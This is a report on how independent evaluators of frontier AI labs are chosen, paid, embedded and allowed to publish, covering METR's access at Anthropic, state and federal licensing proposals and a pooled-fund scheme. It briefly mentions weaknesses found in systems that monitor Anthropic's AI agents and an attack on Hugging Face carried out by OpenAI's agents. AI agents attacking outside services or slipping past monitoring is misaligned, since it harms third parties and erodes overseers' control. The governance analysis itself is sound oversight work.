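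Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three organisations test a model and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they use the same methods and assumptions, the chance could be close to 30%.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, relay a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and lab staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk. METR, one such evaluator, grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Replacing a government tester with several such groups would weaken the government's influence, but it might strengthen the AI safety movement and leave the labs' social influence largely unchanged.

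#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise soon afterwards. An embedded evaluator can question engineers and examine how the company uses its own models.

METR had already tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, but Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

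On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
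|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom later. This gradual approach lets the company learn to trust a new evaluator before sharing its secrets, but it also means the evaluator must please Anthropic before it can publish without permission.

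Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent, and they may not hold shares in the company, according to Clubic.

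### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss them

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers, or a lab that refuses access |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Apparently Anthropic |
| Audits in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, by hiring someone else |
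| Proposed pooled fund | An independent administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | The fund, or a body that can withdraw the evaluator's licence |

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs have given it access and tokens, the units they bill for model use. Funding evaluators through donations removes the simplest reason to flatter a client, but it also gives donors influence over which organisations survive.

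Accenture is a more awkward choice. Its AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, while Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership announced with Anthropic in December 2025. A harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the labs they assess, and Accenture does not appear to meet that condition unless the tie is much smaller than it looks.

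Competition among evaluators can make matters worse if the lab chooses its evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same in AI, since labs mostly choose their own evaluators and often pay them.

#### Licensed verification organisations

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to answer with independent verification organisations, private bodies that a public authority licenses to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues found that the state laws differ a great deal:

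- Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028 by a competent and financially independent auditor.
- California will designate qualified organisations but does not make any company use them.
- Connecticut will try out up to five, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.
- Virginia has only commissioned a study.

Connecticut's reward gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but it also makes passing worth money to them, so the choice of evaluator matters more there.

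A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license most of these organisations. Another, from July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Either bill would restrain labs but give more influence to the Commerce Department, which reportedly removed Collin Burns because of his former employer.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would assign a qualified evaluator to each job. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or too little expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that it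 had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the general idea. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. Rechecking tests of an AI model's behaviour would also be harder than rechecking smoke readings.

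The proposal was written by employees of AI evaluation organisations, which would gain from compulsory evaluations. It acknowledges that many of the bodies it needs do not exist yet.

#### Control over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. Anthropic's announcement ten days later gave METR more freedom than those early demands would have allowed.

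METR's record offers some evidence that it will use that freedom. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

A METR report in November is a weaker test. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is alarming but may also please investors shortly before a stock market listing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have helped competitors go faster. Both points are reasonable, and readers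 have to trust METR for much of the result.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, engineers who hear about the dismissals may tell evaluators less.

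Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take a serious, unresolved problem to the lab's board and, if that fails, to a government body. UK AISI has the expertise to understand such a warning but no power to act on it, while the EU AI Office can order a company to fix its model.
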